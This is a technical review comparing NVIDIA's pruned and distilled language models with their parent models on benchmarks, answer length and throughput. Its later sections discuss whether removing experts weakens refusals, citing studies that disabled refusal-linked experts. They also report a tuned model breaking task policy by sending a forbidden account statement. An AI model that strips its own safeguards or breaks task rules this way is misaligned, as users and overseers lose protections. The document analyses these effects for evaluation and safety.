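| Child before reinforcement learning | 15.63 | 3.20 | 1.40 | 11.2 |
| High-effort run | 21.56 | 6.30 | 1.56 | 13.8 |
| Balanced run | 9.96 | 3.88 | 2.01 | 5.0 |
| Final child (average of the two runs) | 14.28 | 4.79 | 1.73 | 8.3 |

Training only on high-effort problems improved accuracy but made high-effort answers 65% longer than the parent's. The balanced run gave lower accuracy and weakened the effort setting, because answers at all three levels became more similar in length. NVIDIA then averaged the two sets of weights, and the resulting model fell between the two runs at every effort level.

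At low and medium effort, the distilled child's answers were only 4 to 5% longer than the parent's, while the final child's were 28% and 57% longer. Nearly all of the extra length at these settings therefore comes from reinforcement learning, not pruning.

It is hard to say whether this counts as light alignment. The distillation used 84 billion tokens, about 3,400 times the 25 million used to align Nemotron-49B. OpenAI says it trained the parent on "trillions of tokens", so the distillation used at most about 4% as many. The parent also had to generate the distillation text. At the speeds NVIDIA measured, this would take about 6,000 H100-hours for short requests and 33,000 for very long ones, or 0.3% to 1.6% of the 2.1 million H100-hours OpenAI spent on training. Bercovich and colleagues don't report the number of tokens, steps or chip-hours used for the reinforcement learning. The whole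 procedure took little compute compared with training a new model, but nothing published shows that the alignment stage used as few as 25 million tokens.

The published results also omit the distilled child's accuracy before reinforcement learning. A fair test needs four scores, but only the original parent's and the aligned child's are available, so readers can't separate the effects of compression and alignment as they could with Nemotron-49B.

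### Where the child leads

NVIDIA's intended configuration stores the key-value cache in an 8-bit format called FP8. In that configuration, the child's average is 58.67 at high effort against the parent's 58.19, 54.93 against 52.89 at medium, and 48.38 against 44.71 at low. These are the retention rates of 100.8%, 103.9% and 108.2% that NVIDIA advertises. The individual benchmarks vary much more:

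| Benchmark | Parent, low effort | Child, low effort | Change, low | Change, medium | Change, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 43.71 | 56.21 | +12.50 | +4.68 | +1.25 |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 51.88 | 62.89 | +11.01 | +8.75 | +3.75 |
| RULER (synthetic tasks on 128,000 tokens) | 47.28 | 56.11 | +8.83 | +8.73 | +10.20 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.54 | 63.51 | +2.97 | +2.27 | −2.09 |
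| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 4.40 | 5.51 | +1.11 | +0.79 | −2.46 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 75.04 | 75.62 | +0.58 | −0.53 | −1.41 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 40.09 | 38.46 | −1.63 | −2.66 | +0.59 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 34.75 | 28.75 | −6.00 | −5.75 | −6.00 |

The high-effort lead of 0.48 points is too small to mean much, because changing the FP8 cache alone shifts scores by about as much. When NVIDIA tested the child with a simpler version of the cache, its average changed by −0.53, +0.54 and −0.37 points at high, medium and low effort. Some of the individual losses at high effort are better established. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so its fall of 1.41 points is roughly twice the smallest drop a paired comparison could reliably detect. The fall is also consistent with the loss of experts that later training could not replace.

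AIME25 has only 30 problems, so an 11-point gain amounts to about three of them. With a single attempt per problem, this would be well within noise. NVIDIA averaged several attempts, which reduces the noise, and the gain appears at all three effort levels, although the problems are the same each time. Even if the gain is real, it may not reflect new ability, since the parent already scores 77.92 at medium effort.

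RULER contributes about a third of the low-effort lead and more than all of the high-effort lead. A plausible cause of the gain is a change in how the model encodes position, which is separate from pruning and reinforcement learning. The model represents a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers at different speeds, and attention uses the difference between two tokens' angles to measure their distance. If a pair completes a turn every 100,000 tokens, it has the same angle at distances of 0 and 100,000, so it can't distinguish them. A scaling factor slows the rotations so that the model can handle longer texts. OpenAI used a factor of 32, which stretches a range of 4,096 tokens to 131,072. NVIDIA raised it to 56 because some pairs still completed a full turn within the longest distances.

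Bercovich and colleagues acknowledge that tuning this factor might improve the parent too. It would have been an easy test to run, since the factor is a setting and not a learned weight. Without RULER, the averages look different:

| Average of seven benchmarks | Parent | Child | Child's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | 59.96 | 59.05 | −0.91 |
| Medium effort | 54.02 | 55.09 | +1.07 |
| Low effort | 44.34 | 47.28 | +2.94 |

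AA-LCR also tests long texts, so it still provides evidence when RULER is excluded, and the child loses about 6 points on it at every effort level. This loss is notable because NVIDIA chose the attention layers by their effect on AA-LCR, which should have favoured the child. AA-LCR has only 100 questions, so a loss of this size could be due to chance. Still, the two results together suggest that the child became better at RULER's artificial tasks but not at reasoning over real documents, and possibly became worse at the latter.

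### How much of the lead is length

The child's answers are 1.09, 1.57 and 1.28 times as long as its parent's at high, medium and low effort. OpenAI found that the parent's accuracy on most tasks rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its answer length. That makes it possible to estimate how the parent would have scored with answers as long as the child's. If the parent scores S₁ with answers of length t₁ and S₂ with answers of length t₂, its estimated score at a length t between them is

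S(t) = S₁ + (S₂ − S₁) × ln(t/t₁) / ln(t₂/t₁)

At low effort, the child scores 47.28 with 1,730 tokens. The parent scores 44.34 with 1,350 tokens and 54.02 with 3,050. Interpolating between the parent's scores on a logarithmic token scale gives an estimate of about 47.3 at 1,730 tokens, 30% of the way from the lower score to the higher (ln(1.28)/ln(2.26)), which is nearly the same as the child's score.

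| Effort | Parent as tested | Parent at the child's length (estimate) | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 44.34 | 47.3 | 47.28 |
| Medium | 54.02 | 55.9 | 55.09 |
| High | 59.96 | 60.3 (extrapolated) | 59.05 |

The exact tie at low effort is partly luck. NVIDIA also tested both models with a 16-bit cache, and the same calculation on those scores puts the child 1 point ahead at low effort and slightly behind at medium. The parent has no setting that produces answers averaging 1,730 tokens, but an operator could match that average by sending 22% of requests to the parent at medium effort and the rest at low, which would score about 46.5. On this more practical comparison, the child leads the parent by 0.8 points at low effort and ties with it at medium. In all these comparisons, answer length accounts for most of the child's lead on the seven benchmarks.

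Length explains the gains on some benchmarks better than on others. The formula attributes to length about 8 of the 11 points gained on AIME25 at low effort, but fewer than 5 of the 12.5 gained on IFBench. Both estimates assume that answers grew by the same proportion on every benchmark, which NVIDIA does not report. The rest of the IFBench gain probably comes from the training tasks. The model card for NVIDIA's *gpt-oss-puzzle-88B* lists two reinforcement learning datasets that the technical report does not name. Training on one rewards the model for obeying checkable constraints on format and wording, and training on the other rewards it for producing output that fits a given structure. IFBench tests much the same skill. The parent never trained on these datasets, and there is no obvious reason why it would gain less from them than the pruned child did.

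So the near-tie in the average probably combines a real improvement in following precise instructions with a loss on long documents. The improvement is useful, but reinforcement learning explains it much better than the removal of experts does.

### Speed for a whole request

Bercovich and colleagues acknowledge the longer answers and argue that some of the time saved by compression can reasonably go to longer reasoning. They compare the models by completed requests per second, dividing each model's maximum speed in tokens per second by its average answer length. On a node of eight H100 chips, the child produces tokens 1.6 times as fast as the parent. Adjusted for length, it completes 1.48 times as many requests at high effort, 1.03 times as many at medium and 1.29 times as many at low.

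This is a strong argument for using the child. At low effort it is both faster and more accurate than the parent, and it doesn't matter to an operator whether the accuracy came from extra tokens. At high effort, excluding RULER, the operator loses about a point of accuracy but can serve nearly 50% more requests.

However, NVIDIA calculated these rates from the speed on 64,000-token prompts with answers of the same length, while average answers on the benchmarks were between 1,700 and 14,000 tokens. With 4,000-token prompts and answers, the key-value cache limits speed less, and the child is only 1.22 times as fast as its parent. Dividing that figure by the increase in answer length gives about 12% more requests at high effort, but 22% fewer at medium and 5% fewer at low. The child could therefore be slower per request than its parent for ordinary chat on a full node. On a single H100, the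 parent nearly fills the chip's memory, so the child's advantage is much larger. It is 2.44 times as fast on short requests, which is enough to outweigh its longer answers at every effort level.

### HyperNova-60B, a smaller child of the same parent

The Spanish company Multiverse Computing compressed gpt-oss-120B further. Its first version, which Multiverse Computing's *HyperNova-60B* (2026) describes, came out in January 2026 with 59 billion parameters. NVIDIA tested the checkpoint available on 11 February, with a 16-bit cache:

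| | High effort | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, average score | 59.20 | 53.66 | 45.41 |
| gpt-oss-puzzle-88B | 59.44 | 56.64 | 50.61 |
| HyperNova-60B | 51.86 | 46.23 | 38.77 |
| HyperNova-60B's answer length relative to the parent | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.19 |

HyperNova-60B also writes longer answers than the parent but scores about 7 points lower, so longer answers are not always better. Damage to a reasoning model can make its reasoning wander, which adds tokens without improving the answer. Correcting HyperNova's scores with the formula above would be wrong, because that would treat its extra length as an advantage.

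Running the parent at lower effort is also a useful baseline for judging compression. On the eight-chip node, the unmodified parent at medium effort scores higher than HyperNova-60B at high effort and completes 3.3 times as many requests. An operator with enough memory would do better to lower the parent's effort than to use HyperNova-60B. HyperNova-60B makes more sense on a single smaller chip, since its weights need 32 gigabytes and the parent's need about 65.

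Multiverse Computing's *HyperNova 60B 2602* (2026) gives a more favourable account, reporting that the January model matched its parent on every major reasoning evaluation. However, the same article gives the model 71 on MMLU-Pro, while Multiverse Computing's *HyperNova 60B 2602* model card gives the parent 78. The article does report a weakness in tool calling, where a model has to produce precisely structured requests to other software. The compressed model scored 25 on BFCL, a test of this skill, compared with 64 for the parent. Developers discovered the weakness when they tried to use the model in agents. Multiverse Computing then trained it on thousands of examples written by a larger teacher model, and the score rose to 62.

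Multiverse Computing released a further version, *HyperNova 60B 2605*, in May 2026. The child trails its parent on ten of eleven benchmarks but leads on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, by 68.68 to 62.75. The lead is large, but the parent's score looks low. The February model card listed 66 for the parent on the same benchmark at medium effort, and a model should not normally do worse when it reasons for longer, as the parent did in the May test. The two cards used different evaluation software, so the test setup may be at fault. Here too, the child received training that the parent did not.

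Multiverse Computing (2026) also reports that HyperNova-60B scored 29.3 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of its parent model run at low reasoning effort, "gpt-oss-120b (low)". In a February article, updated in June, the company lists gpt-oss-120B among the models that clearly outscore HyperNova-60B. A compressed reasoning model can appear better or worse than its parent depending on which effort setting is used in the comparison.

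### Refusals after expert removal

OpenAI gave the parent substantial safety training using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. It tested the parent on requests for prohibited content, realistic multi-turn conversations and known jailbreaks. The parent's results were generally close to those of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, but it was weaker at obeying the developer's system message when a user tried to override it.

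NVIDIA's report has no comparable test of the child. The model card lists the same eight capability benchmarks and refers readers to a separate subcard on safety and security. Neither the report nor the main card gives an attack success rate for the parent or the child.

There are some reasons to expect that refusals survived. The distillation prompts included safety topics and the parent model generated the answers, so the child was trained on examples of the parent's refusals. The reinforcement learning used a low learning rate and did not reward compliance with harmful requests. In a very different kind of training, OpenAI did reward such compliance to try to produce a version of gpt-oss-120B without refusals, and found the approach highly effective.

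The method of choosing experts is more worrying because it could give a very low score to an expert that matters only for refusals. An expert's score is an average over the sample text, and safety examples make up only 0.1% of NVIDIA's published dataset. Suppose that removing one expert causes an error of 10 in the layer's output on harmful requests and no error elsewhere, and that these requests supply 0.1% of the tokens. Its score is 0.01. Another expert whose removal causes an error of 0.05 on every token scores five times as high, so it is more likely to be kept. These numbers are invented, and NVIDIA does not report the mix of text it used for scoring.

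Such experts may well exist. *SafeStart* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers disabled a few experts linked to refusal and the model stopped refusing. Those researchers targeted the experts deliberately, whereas pruning for efficiency would remove them only by accident. *SafeStart* itself studies a more ordinary case, in which an operator runs fewer experts per token to save time, and proposes a fix to restore the original model's refusals. *RAZOR* (2026), which introduces another method for deleting experts, warns that pruning can change safety-related responses even when average task performance holds up. It recommends separate safety tests before deploying a pruned model.

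Reinforcement learning could also have changed refusals indirectly. The parent learned to refuse by reasoning about rules, and NVIDIA's training changed how long the child reasons while rewarding only correct or well-formed answers. Longer reasoning might help the child recognise a harmful request, or it might lead it to justify answering. Both models' weights are public, so they can be compared directly on the same requests, and the comparison should cover all three effort settings.

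The published evidence for HyperNova-60B is no better. The February and May model cards contain no safety benchmark, and Multiverse Computing advises users that "compression may affect some behaviors". This is a practical concern because the model lost tool calling and the company's reasoning benchmarks barely showed it.

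## Two 2026 Nemotron models compared with stronger parents

Nemotron-49B and gpt-oss-puzzle-88B both gained their leads over their parents after extra training that the parents never had. In 2026 NVIDIA also compressed two of its own models, Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron 3.5 Super, which had already been through long instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The compressed models score lower than their parents on nearly every benchmark. The main exception is a test of tool use, where one compressed model leads by 4.4 points after reinforcement learning on that skill. These results suggest the hypothesis that a compressed model outperforms its parent only where the parent's own tuning left room for improvement.

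Both parents have about 120 billion parameters, of which 12 to 13 billion are active for each token. Each has 40 mixture-of-experts layers, 8 attention layers and 40 Mamba layers. A Mamba layer keeps a fixed-size state instead of a cache that grows with the text.

### Puzzle-75B: three rounds of pruning

Puzzle estimates the damage to a child model by adding up separate scores for each substitution. This estimate can be badly wrong when two layers do much the same work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing either layer alone causes damage of 0.02 but removing both causes damage of 0.30. The separate scores add up to only 0.04.

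Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, therefore pruned Nemotron 3 Super in rounds. After each round, they briefly retrained the smaller model by distillation and scored its remaining parts again. In the example, removing the first layer would raise the second layer's score to 0.28, so the solver would probably keep the second layer.

| Round | Cut | Distillation afterwards |
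|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert weights to 75% of the parent's, Mamba state from 128 to 96 channels | 24 billion tokens |
| 2 | Expert weights to 60% of the parent's | 43.2 billion |
| 3 | Experts used per token from 22 to an average of 11 | 52.8 billion |

The resulting model, Puzzle-75B for short, has 75 billion parameters, of which 9 billion are active. Pruning in three rounds rather than a single step raised the average score on ten benchmarks slightly, from 68.48 to 69.05.

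The engineers then distilled the child model on longer sequences, first 128,000 tokens and then 512,000, using up to 100 billion tokens. Unlike Nemotron-51B, which failed on long documents, Puzzle-75B stays within 2 points of its parent on RULER, even with a million tokens of text.

Compression had hurt software engineering most, so the last stage was reinforcement learning on that skill. Bercovich and colleagues reused a stage of the parent's training. In the first phase, the model trains on single steps of tool use. In the second, it works through whole tasks in a sandbox for up to 200 turns. They ran the stage at four learning rates and averaged the resulting weights. They describe the effect as "small".

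That is unsurprising if the parent had already learned most of what this stage trains and passed some of it on through distillation. Puzzle-75B is also the closest case so far to a matched comparison, because its extra alignment came from the parent's own programme.

### Behind on 20 of 23 tests

The table gives the scores at 16 bits for 15 of the 23 tests. The last column shows the child's lead when NVIDIA stored most of both models' weights in a 4-bit format.

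| Benchmark | Parent | Puzzle-75B | Child's lead | Lead at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-V2 (judged chat) | 72.8 | 68.6 | −4.2 | −3.6 |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 59.5 | 56.9 | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| AIME25 | 92.2 | 89.7 | −2.5 | 0.0 |
| HLE | 18.5 | 16.5 | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| MMLU-ProX (multilingual knowledge) | 79.5 | 77.5 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| GPQA | 80.5 | 78.6 | −1.9 | −1.7 |
| SciCode | 42.3 | 40.6 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
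| RULER, 1 million tokens | 93.9 | 92.2 | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| IFBench | 73.4 | 71.9 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 83.8 | 82.4 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| TauBench Airline (customer service) | 56.9 | 55.8 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.1 | 81.1 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 56.6 | 56.6 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| AA-LCR | 56.8 | 56.9 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| TauBench Telecom | 61.1 | 61.5 | +0.4 | −3.5 |

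The child scores lower than its parent on 20 of the 23 tests, ties on one and leads on two, with an average deficit of 1.5 points across all 23. Several of the deficits are small enough to be noise on their own, but two equally good models would be very unlikely to produce 20 deficits in 23 tests. The two leads are much weaker evidence, since the 0.1 lead on AA-LCR is a tenth of one question and both leads become deficits at 4 bits.

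Answer length does not distort this comparison much. Pruning made the child wordier, as it did with gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, but later training reversed this, and the parent's answers are now about 6% longer than the child's.

Puzzle-75B trails its parent most on Arena-Hard-V2, a later version of the benchmark on which Nemotron-49B trailed its own parent until its helpfulness alignment. Puzzle-75B had no comparable alignment stage, which supports the view that alignment produced Nemotron-49B's lead.

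Operators still have good reason to use the child, which generates about twice as many total tokens per second as its parent at the same speed per user. But none of the 23 tests measures whether it still refuses harmful requests.

### Bolt: a better parent and a larger loss

NVIDIA built the second parent, Nemotron 3.5 Super, from the first. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the developers distilled it from a larger model on a trillion tokens, then gave it supervised tuning followed by reinforcement learning from checkable answers and human preferences. They next trained copies of it as specialists in agent tasks, reasoning, chat and vision, and used on-policy distillation to combine the specialists' skills in one model. For each token that the student writes, the training signal is

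A = ln p_T − ln p_S

where p_T is the specialist's probability for the token and p_S the student's. If the specialist gives a token 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.10.

To compress this parent, NVIDIA used Star Elastic, which chooses the architecture by training. The engineers rank the experts in each layer by importance, and a small network learns how many to keep. During the search, the network blends the options by weight. If it gives a weight of 0.3 to keeping 240 experts and 0.7 to keeping 496, the 240 top-ranked experts count fully and the next 256 count at 0.7. Because these weights are continuous, the distillation loss can shift them toward the better option. A second loss penalizes any design more than 5% away from the target size. As the search goes on, the weight concentrates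 on a single option.

The resulting child model, Bolt, has 74 billion parameters and uses 9 experts per token instead of 22. NVIDIA distilled it on 120 billion tokens, which took 128 chips about 64 hours. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), it then averaged 54.74 on nine benchmarks, compared with 57.58 for the parent.

Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompress*, report the same compression and averages, and add that the older Nemotron 3 Super scored 45.44. The compressed model therefore beats that uncompressed 120-billion-parameter model by 9.3 points, even though it scores 2.8 points below its own parent. The entire lead comes from the better parent, so a comparison with an older model of the parent's size is little evidence of what compression does.

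### Supervised tuning and a lead in tool use

Bolt's further training used far more data than the 25 million tokens of light alignment. The supervised stage drew on the parent's own tuning data, about 54 billion tokens, with more weight on images and web browsing. Two sets of examples for web and screen use alone came to nearly 20 billion tokens. Bolt then went through reinforcement learning, first with a reward model and then on tool use and software engineering.

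Tool-use training on a simulated Model Context Protocol (MCP) server raised Bolt's score on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, from about 48 to 56. MCP is a standard for connecting models to other software. A grader checks each answer against a list of claims, and a task counts as a pass only if the average claim score reaches 0.75, so improving from one claim in four to two does not raise the benchmark score. With more training, Bolt continued to satisfy more claims, but its official score stopped rising.

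The next table gives final scores for Bolt at 16 bits, with the older Nemotron 3 Super for reference.

| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Super | Parent (3.5 Super) | Bolt | Bolt's lead over parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 52.80 | 51.20 | 55.60 | +4.40 |
| PinchBench (agent tasks) | 80.36 | 90.25 | 90.35 | +0.10 |
| AA-LCR | 58.44 | 68.81 | 67.38 | −1.43 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 22.77 | 71.50 | 70.00 | −1.50 |
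| GPQA Diamond | 78.60 | 90.78 | 88.83 | −1.95 |
| SciCode | 35.11 | 47.27 | 44.49 | −2.78 |
| Tau3 Banking (customer service) | 12.37 | 19.85 | 17.01 | −2.84 |
| HLE | 20.30 | 31.84 | 28.73 | −3.11 |
| GDPVal-AA (office work) | 12.27 | 34.48 | 31.13 | −3.35 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 26.68 | 25.98 | 21.80 | −4.18 |
| IFBench | 71.92 | 73.04 | 68.71 | −4.33 |
| WebArena (web tasks from screenshots) | not given | 57.40 | 50.25 | −7.15 |
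| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 39.61 | 61.94 | 53.93 | −8.01 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 14.64 | 69.24 | 56.14 | −13.10 |

Bolt trails on 12 of the 14 measures and is 3.5 points behind on average over the whole table. Of the other two, PinchBench is practically a tie, so MCP-Atlas is the only measure on which Bolt may lead.

On the 500 public tasks of MCP-Atlas, which NVIDIA ran itself, Bolt passed 278 and its parent passed 256. Each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a paired comparison would need a lead of about 4.4 points to be statistically significant, and Bolt's lead is 4.4. This is also the best of 14 results, which makes it more likely to be due to chance. The 8-point gain during training is more reliable. NVIDIA designed Bolt to run with its experts stored in about 2 bits per weight, and in that form it scores 52.2%, only five tasks ahead of the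 parent.

The largest loss is in the non-hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and it concerns honesty more than ability. Among the questions a model does not answer correctly, this rate is the share on which it avoids giving a false answer, for example by saying that it does not know. Combined with the accuracy scores, the rates imply that the parent answers about 23% of all questions wrongly and Bolt about 34%.

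The older Nemotron 3 Super scored only 14.64 on this measure, so the parent probably acquired most of its caution in later training. NVIDIA's preference tuning of the parent included training in abstention, or declining to answer when unsure, and NVIDIA describes no such step for Bolt. The published scores do not show whether compression or the tuning that followed it weakened this behavior. Bolt lost much more on this measure than its average would suggest. Refusing harmful requests is also a trained behavior and could have weakened too, but the table contains no test of it.

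### Answers written by other models

Part of Bolt's supervised data came from Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, two strong models made by other companies. Their answers can give Bolt knowledge and methods that its parent lacks, which distillation from the parent cannot do. Any lead Bolt has over its parent may therefore come from those models' ability rather than from the alignment method.

NVIDIA chose the Kimi K3 data to target seven named benchmarks and included a very small share of GLM 5.2 recordings aimed at MCP-Atlas. Before the tool-use reinforcement learning, Bolt scored about 48, below its parent's 51.2, so the GLM recordings alone had not put it ahead. They may still have helped, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and examples of successful tool use would make success more common. Training a second child with the same reinforcement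 learning but without the GLM recordings would show how much they mattered.

The Kimi K3 data are a weaker explanation because the parent, Nemotron 3.5 Super, was also trained on data from Kimi K3. Kimi K3 generated the parent's mathematics and science answers, and GLM 5.2 generated its solutions to programming contests. The final table includes four of the seven targeted benchmarks (AA-LCR, GPQA Diamond, SciCode and Terminal-Bench), and Bolt scores below its parent on all four.

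Still, Bolt's extra training on the same data may have helped it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that scores kept improving over several passes through Kimi K3's answers, whereas an earlier model had largely stopped improving after one pass through DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers.

### How much room the parent had left

NVIDIA does not report the parent's MCP-Atlas score after the same tool-use training. The closest substitute comes from Surge AI, a company that produces training data. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained the uncompressed parent in five separate reinforcement learning runs, each on one set of tasks.

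They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W and trains a small correction BA, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank is 32, B and A together have 262,144 parameters, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W.

One course placed the model in a simulated company whose mail, calendar and files were available as MCP tools, a setup much like Bolt's training. The uncompressed parent's score rose from 14.8 to 27.5 on AutomationBench, another group's test of office tasks, and from 54.8 to 67.6 on one of Surge AI's own tests. A gain about a third as large on MCP-Atlas would erase Bolt's lead, so the parent would most likely still be ahead if it had received the same training as Bolt.

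The parent gained 4.5 to 13.8 points on all twelve of the study's main benchmarks, although one of the gains was within noise. So the parent still had plenty of room to improve, even after very thorough post-training. The hypothesis needs a second condition, because if room to improve were enough, Bolt should lead much more often.

| Skill | Parent's gain from light reinforcement learning | Bolt's own reinforcement learning | Bolt's lead |
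|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +12.7 and +12.8 (two other tests) | Simulated MCP server | +4.4 (MCP-Atlas) |
| Command-line tasks | +6.3 (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | None at 16 bits | −8.0 |
| Precise instructions | +4.5 (IFBench) | General preference tuning only | −4.3 |

The parent had room to improve on all three skills, but Bolt beats it only on the one that NVIDIA specifically trained. Even on that skill, Bolt had to gain more from training than it lost in compression. On MCP-Atlas, it started about 3 points below its parent and then gained 8.

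The parent's history also suggests why tool use was a good target. It was much better than its predecessor at web research and command-line work, and its agent specialist had trained on search, terminal and software tasks. But the parent scored slightly below its predecessor on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that NVIDIA's report on the parent does not include.

The room for improvement also depends on the test. The study's coding training raised the parent's score by 5.2 points on SWE-bench Pro V2 but lowered it by 0.5 points on the older SWE-bench Verified. Puzzle-75B, which only repeated its parent's software training, may also have had little room to improve.

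### Possible counterexamples

A counterexample would be a compressed model that outperforms its parent on a skill without any new training on that skill. Puzzle-75B's two leads over its parent are too small and unstable to qualify. The RULER gain of gpt-oss-puzzle-88B is a better candidate because a changed position setting probably caused it, but the parent could have used that setting too.

Hyeon and Do (2026), in *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression*, tested a wider set of compressed models, made by pruning or merging experts in two instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma 4 26B. The compressed models kept 50%, 62.5% or 75% of the expert weights. The average score over 28 benchmarks fell from 48.37 to 39.01. One pass over 3,000 ordinary web documents raised it to 42.50, recovering 37% of the loss.

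This light tuning mainly repaired fluency, as the compressed models had begun to repeat themselves or stop early. The largest gains came on step-by-step reasoning and multiple-choice questions, while mathematics and coding barely changed. On average, the compressed models still did not come close to their parents. However, the web text used for tuning did not target any particular skill, so the result does not rule out that targeted alignment could put a compressed model ahead of its parent.

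### Tool-use training and broken rules

Tuning for ability can also change whether a model follows the rules of its task. In one AutomationBench task, the user asks the model to send account statements under the company's standard policy. The uncompressed Nemotron 3.5 Super never opened the inbox that contained the policy, and sent a statement that the policy forbade. After the tool-use training, it read the policy first and sent only the permitted statement.

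Mehta and Chen also tested the model trained on questions about documents. Its pass rate on AutomationBench rose by 8 points, but the share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule also rose, from 34.7% to 40.0%. With the tool-use course, that share fell from 37.3% to 32.5%.

The rewards probably explain the difference. The document course rewarded only correct content, while the tool-use course cut the reward to zero or below if the model changed something it should have left alone. NVIDIA says that Bolt's tool-use tasks required the model to reach a goal, but doesn't say whether forbidden actions were penalized. The MCP-Atlas score alone therefore cannot show whether Bolt became more careful with tools or only more effective.

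## Minitron: capability and safety of pruned and distilled models

Before Puzzle, NVIDIA compressed models with a simpler method called Minitron, which removes the least active parts of a network and retrains the rest by distillation. These models mostly score below their parents, with a few exceptions in mathematics, programming and tool use. Independent researchers have also tested Minitron models for safety, but they probably compared a compressed model without safety tuning to a parent that had it. Experiments that prune models after alignment give better evidence on refusals.

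### The 2024 recipe

Muralidharan and colleagues first applied Minitron to NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B. They rank neurons, attention heads and embedding channels by how strongly they respond to 1,024 samples of training text. To score a neuron, they average the size of its activation over each sample, then square these averages, add them and take the square root. A neuron that averages 3 on one sample and 1 on another therefore scores higher (√10, or 3.16) than one that averages 2 on both (√8, or 2.83), although their overall averages are the same. The method needs no gradients, so it takes little compute even for large models.

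Distillation then restores the pruned model far better than ordinary training does. In a test with equal compute, a pruned 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.6 on MMLU, no better than guessing, after ordinary training on 150 billion tokens. With distillation on 100 billion tokens, it scored 37.8. Pruning in two stages, with an 8-billion-parameter model in between, raised the score to 42.5.

In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) extended the Minitron recipe to models whose pretraining data NVIDIA did not have. They found that a teacher gives poorer guidance on text unlike its training data, so they first trained the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's data at a low learning rate. This step, which they call teacher correction, lowered the validation loss by more than 6%. It works equally well when run in parallel with distillation.

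"LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice: The Minitron Approach" compresses Mistral NeMo 12B to 8 billion parameters, using 380 billion tokens for distillation, and Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion, using 94 billion tokens. The 4B model has a width-pruned version, which keeps all 32 layers but makes them narrower, and a depth-pruned version, which drops 16 layers. All of these models are pruned from base models that had not yet had instruction or safety tuning. They are trained to match the teacher's probabilities on existing text, whereas the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are trained on reasoning that R1 wrote.

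### Scores above the teacher before alignment

The 8B child of Mistral NeMo beats both versions of its teacher on two of nine benchmarks:

| | Original teacher (12B) | Corrected teacher (12B) | Child (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 23.8 | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.4 | 55.7 | 58.5 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 42.6 | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| MMLU | 69.0 | 70.1 | 69.5 |
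| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 65.1 | 62.3 | 64.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.8 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| XLSum (summaries) | 33.4 | 31.9 | 32.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 85.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 82.2 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

The HumanEval lead of 12.4 points is too large to be noise, but a general improvement in programming should also appear on MBPP, a very similar test, and there the child trails the corrected teacher by 4.1 points. HumanEval scores for base models may also depend heavily on whether the model continues the program in the expected form. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8 as a base model and 72.6 after Meta tuned it.

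The 2.8-point lead over the corrected teacher on GSM8K is about the smallest that a paired comparison could detect. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the first Minitron 8B led its 15B parent by the same margin, 51.3 to 48.5.

New training data may account for some of this. NVIDIA's data for continued training included a small amount of question-answering and alignment-style text, according to the model card for *Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B Depth Base*, and NVIDIA describes the 8B model's data the same way. Sreenivas and colleagues think the dataset probably contributed to the 8B's gains, though they note that the child trained only on the distillation loss. The text can still matter under that loss because the teacher's predictions depend on the preceding text. Halfway through a correct worked solution, the teacher may predict the next step better than it would after its own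 mistakes, and the child learns from those better predictions.

The corrected teacher partly tests whether new text explains the child's gains. It trained on about 100 billion tokens of the same data and improved on neither GSM8K nor HumanEval. However, the child trained on 380 billion tokens, so a fairer test would train the teacher on all of them. New text is a weaker explanation for the gains of the first Minitron 8B, whose parent had already trained on both datasets used for the child.

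### Scores after alignment

Before alignment, the 4B models scored below Llama 3.1 8B on every benchmark. Sreenivas and colleagues then aligned all their compressed models the same way, with supervised tuning on mathematics and code, supervised tuning on instructions, and two rounds of preference tuning. They compared the resulting models with Meta's aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's alignment | 4B width | 4B depth | 8B from Mistral NeMo |
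|---|---|---|---|---|
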